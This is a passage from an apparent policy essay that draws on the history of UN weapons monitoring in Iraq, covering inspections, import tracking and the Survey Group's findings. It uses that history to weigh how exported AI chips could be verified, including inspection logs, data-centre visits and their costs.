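The hardest missile to judge was the Samoud, which Iraq said had a range of 149 km, just under the permitted limit. Inspectors weighed its parts and measured its fuel tanks to check whether it could fly further. A laboratory faces the same problem when it tests a chip designed to fall just under a performance limit.

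These methods verified end use quite well because the machines made products that inspectors could see on the factory floor, such as combustion chambers. UNSCOM was also considering recorders for the machines' control units, which would have given inspectors a log of each machine's work. Such a log is closer to what a chip inspector needs, especially if the owner can't edit it.

Biological work was harder to monitor. Iraq admitted making 2,200 litres of aflatoxin, a poison from mould, in small glass jars. A camera pointed at a fermenter could not show whether it contained a vaccine or a weapon. Some important sites therefore had to report monthly on their staff, research, laboratory animals, and water and electricity use. Inspectors checked these reports against documents on site. No single figure would prove that a laboratory was making weapons, but an unexplained change gave inspectors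 a reason to visit.

### Imports under Resolution 1051

The inventory would soon have become outdated if Iraq had been able to buy new machines unnoticed. In March 1996 the Security Council unanimously approved a system for tracking imports, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996). The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1051* (1996) required Iraq to report its planned purchases of listed dual-use items to a joint UNSCOM and IAEA unit. Other governments had to report planned sales from their territory, as well as any attempt they heard about to get around the system.

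The unit received reports from both buyers and sellers, so it could spot a sale that only one of them had reported. Inspectors then followed the item to the factory that had ordered it and recorded its stated purpose. They could destroy an unreported import if nobody could explain it adequately.

This was a notification system rather than a licensing one, although a separate UN committee still had to approve sales while sanctions lasted. BIS has no matching reports from foreign buyers of chips. Requiring them would help catch a careless smuggler or a dishonest reseller, but would help less if the buyer and seller agreed on the same false story.

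UNMOVIC (2006), the UN body that replaced UNSCOM, wrote that import monitoring had given "a high degree of confidence" that nobody had diverted dual-use items to weapons. But UNSCOM had warned in 1999 that its missile inspectors could not be relied on to discover unreported imports of banned items if Iraq stored them or used them at unlisted sites. Sanctions also kept the number of imports low, so the monitoring system never had to handle a normal volume of trade.

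### What the monitors could not settle

UNSCOM was confident that it could monitor declared missile work and declared or identified machines, but much less confident about anything small or hidden. Even at a listed factory, staff could design a banned missile or make a few prototype parts and clear away the evidence before inspectors arrived. Large-scale production would leave more evidence and take longer to hide, but someone misusing chips could clear away the evidence in seconds.

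Iraq also had some warning of "no-notice" visits. Inspectors had to drive five or six hours from Baghdad to reach sites in the north or south, and Iraq worked hard to predict where they would go next. A 2002 CIA paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, reports that Iraq occasionally manipulated the cameras.

Inspectors found some things Iraq had not declared. In early 1996 they discovered a pilot plant for ammonium perchlorate, a missile propellant ingredient, at an unlisted site. UNSCOM also established that Iraq had imported banned gyroscopes for long-range missiles in 1995. But UNSCOM learned of one secret missile project only when Iraq admitted it in 1995, more than two years after the work had reportedly stopped.

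In August 1995, Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons industry, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over many documents, which showed that it had misled UNSCOM for four years. UNSCOM had to withdraw some of its earlier positive findings because it had based them on Iraq's own declarations. Its monitors never received the full account of the old weapons programmes that they were meant to start from.

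Short postings made this worse. Most inspectors came on loan from their governments for three months, and a new member of the chemical team needed about two months to learn how Iraq's industry worked.

### How monitoring ended

Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in stages during 1998, and they left that December, just before American and British air strikes. IPS reported that the strikes, along with a spying scandal involving American members of UNSCOM, made Iraq more opposed to letting monitors return. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concludes that an inspectorate must be independent and be seen as independent. American officials inspecting data centres in China would have similar trouble being seen as independent.

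Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, according to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), and lasted until just before the American-led invasion in March 2003. *UN Inspections in Iraq*, an assessment from January 2003, counted more than 350 inspections in the first two months, none of which found banned weapons. UNMOVIC did find that a newer version of the Samoud missile could fly further than 150 km, and began destroying them.

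In the same period, the IAEA settled a dispute over the end use of high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq wanted. The US government claimed they were for centrifuges, while Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. Inspectors examined the tubes, read the design documents and questioned the engineers. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of any purpose other than rockets. The tubes' specification alone could not have settled the dispute, because people could argue that it suited either use.

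### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons with far more freedom than the UN ever had. The group reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. It also thought that the tubes were most likely for rockets, and that Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild some of his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

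These findings support UNMOVIC's view that monitoring had largely worked. The support matters because UNMOVIC, a UN inspectorate, was judging the UN's own work. UNMOVIC claims that Iraq worked on banned missiles only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were there, except for some early projects that Iraq dropped once monitoring began. That is a little generous, since Iraq imported the gyroscopes in 1995. Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis said that inspections had deterred them, but Iraq was also under sanctions and the threat of attack, so nobody can tell how much the tags and cameras contributed.

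The UN's unanswered questions did not reliably indicate what weapons Iraq still had. In July 1998 an inspector found an air force document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it claimed. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) cited a CIA report that Iraq might be hiding up to 6,000 chemical weapons. The Survey Group found no such stockpile, only small numbers of old munitions.

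Iraq secretly destroyed weapons without UN witnesses or adequate records, which made it almost impossible for Iraq to prove that they were gone. Chip owners could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If a company throws away 500 broken chips and keeps no evidence, an inspector can't tell whether it sold them to a smuggler instead.

The UN's knowledge of Iraq's machines also went out of date quickly once its inspectors had left. UNMOVIC (2005) knew of about 7,900 monitored dual-use items that had been at 109 sites, but could not trace all those that had been removed. Its spokesman had told RFE/RL (2004) that it had only "a snapshot" from March 2003.

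### Access that no chip buyer has granted

UNSCOM had a budget of about $35 million a year, not counting most salaries or the spy planes that governments lent it. It estimated that future monitoring would need more than 350 staff and more than $75 million a year. For 300 sites, that is about $250,000 per site each year. At that rate, monitoring the 88 large data centres that could hold all the chips approved for China would cost $22 million a year without adjusting for inflation, or about 5% of the budget requested for BIS.

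Iraq's consent would be much harder to reproduce. Iraq had lost a war, and the Security Council had imposed the inspections under its power to enforce peace. Sanctions gave Iraq a reason to cooperate, and the Council's permanent members could threaten force when it didn't. Even this pressure weakened as the permanent members began to disagree, and Iraq exploited the split. The UN also had to watch only one country, while exported chips are spread across many.

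The veteran inspector whom PNNL interviewed calls these "dream conditions" and doubts that any state would agree to them in an ordinary treaty. UNMOVIC also thinks the right to go anywhere at any time is unlikely to be a model for future inspections.

Proposals for verifying chips would give inspectors far less power than they had in Iraq. Avellar and Grunewald classify on-site inspection as "invasive", although their inspector would mainly examine a sample of servers and the inventory records. In Iraq, inspectors could also search computers, copy any document, question any employee and install their own cameras to keep recording after they left. China has not even agreed to let American officials choose the date of a visit.
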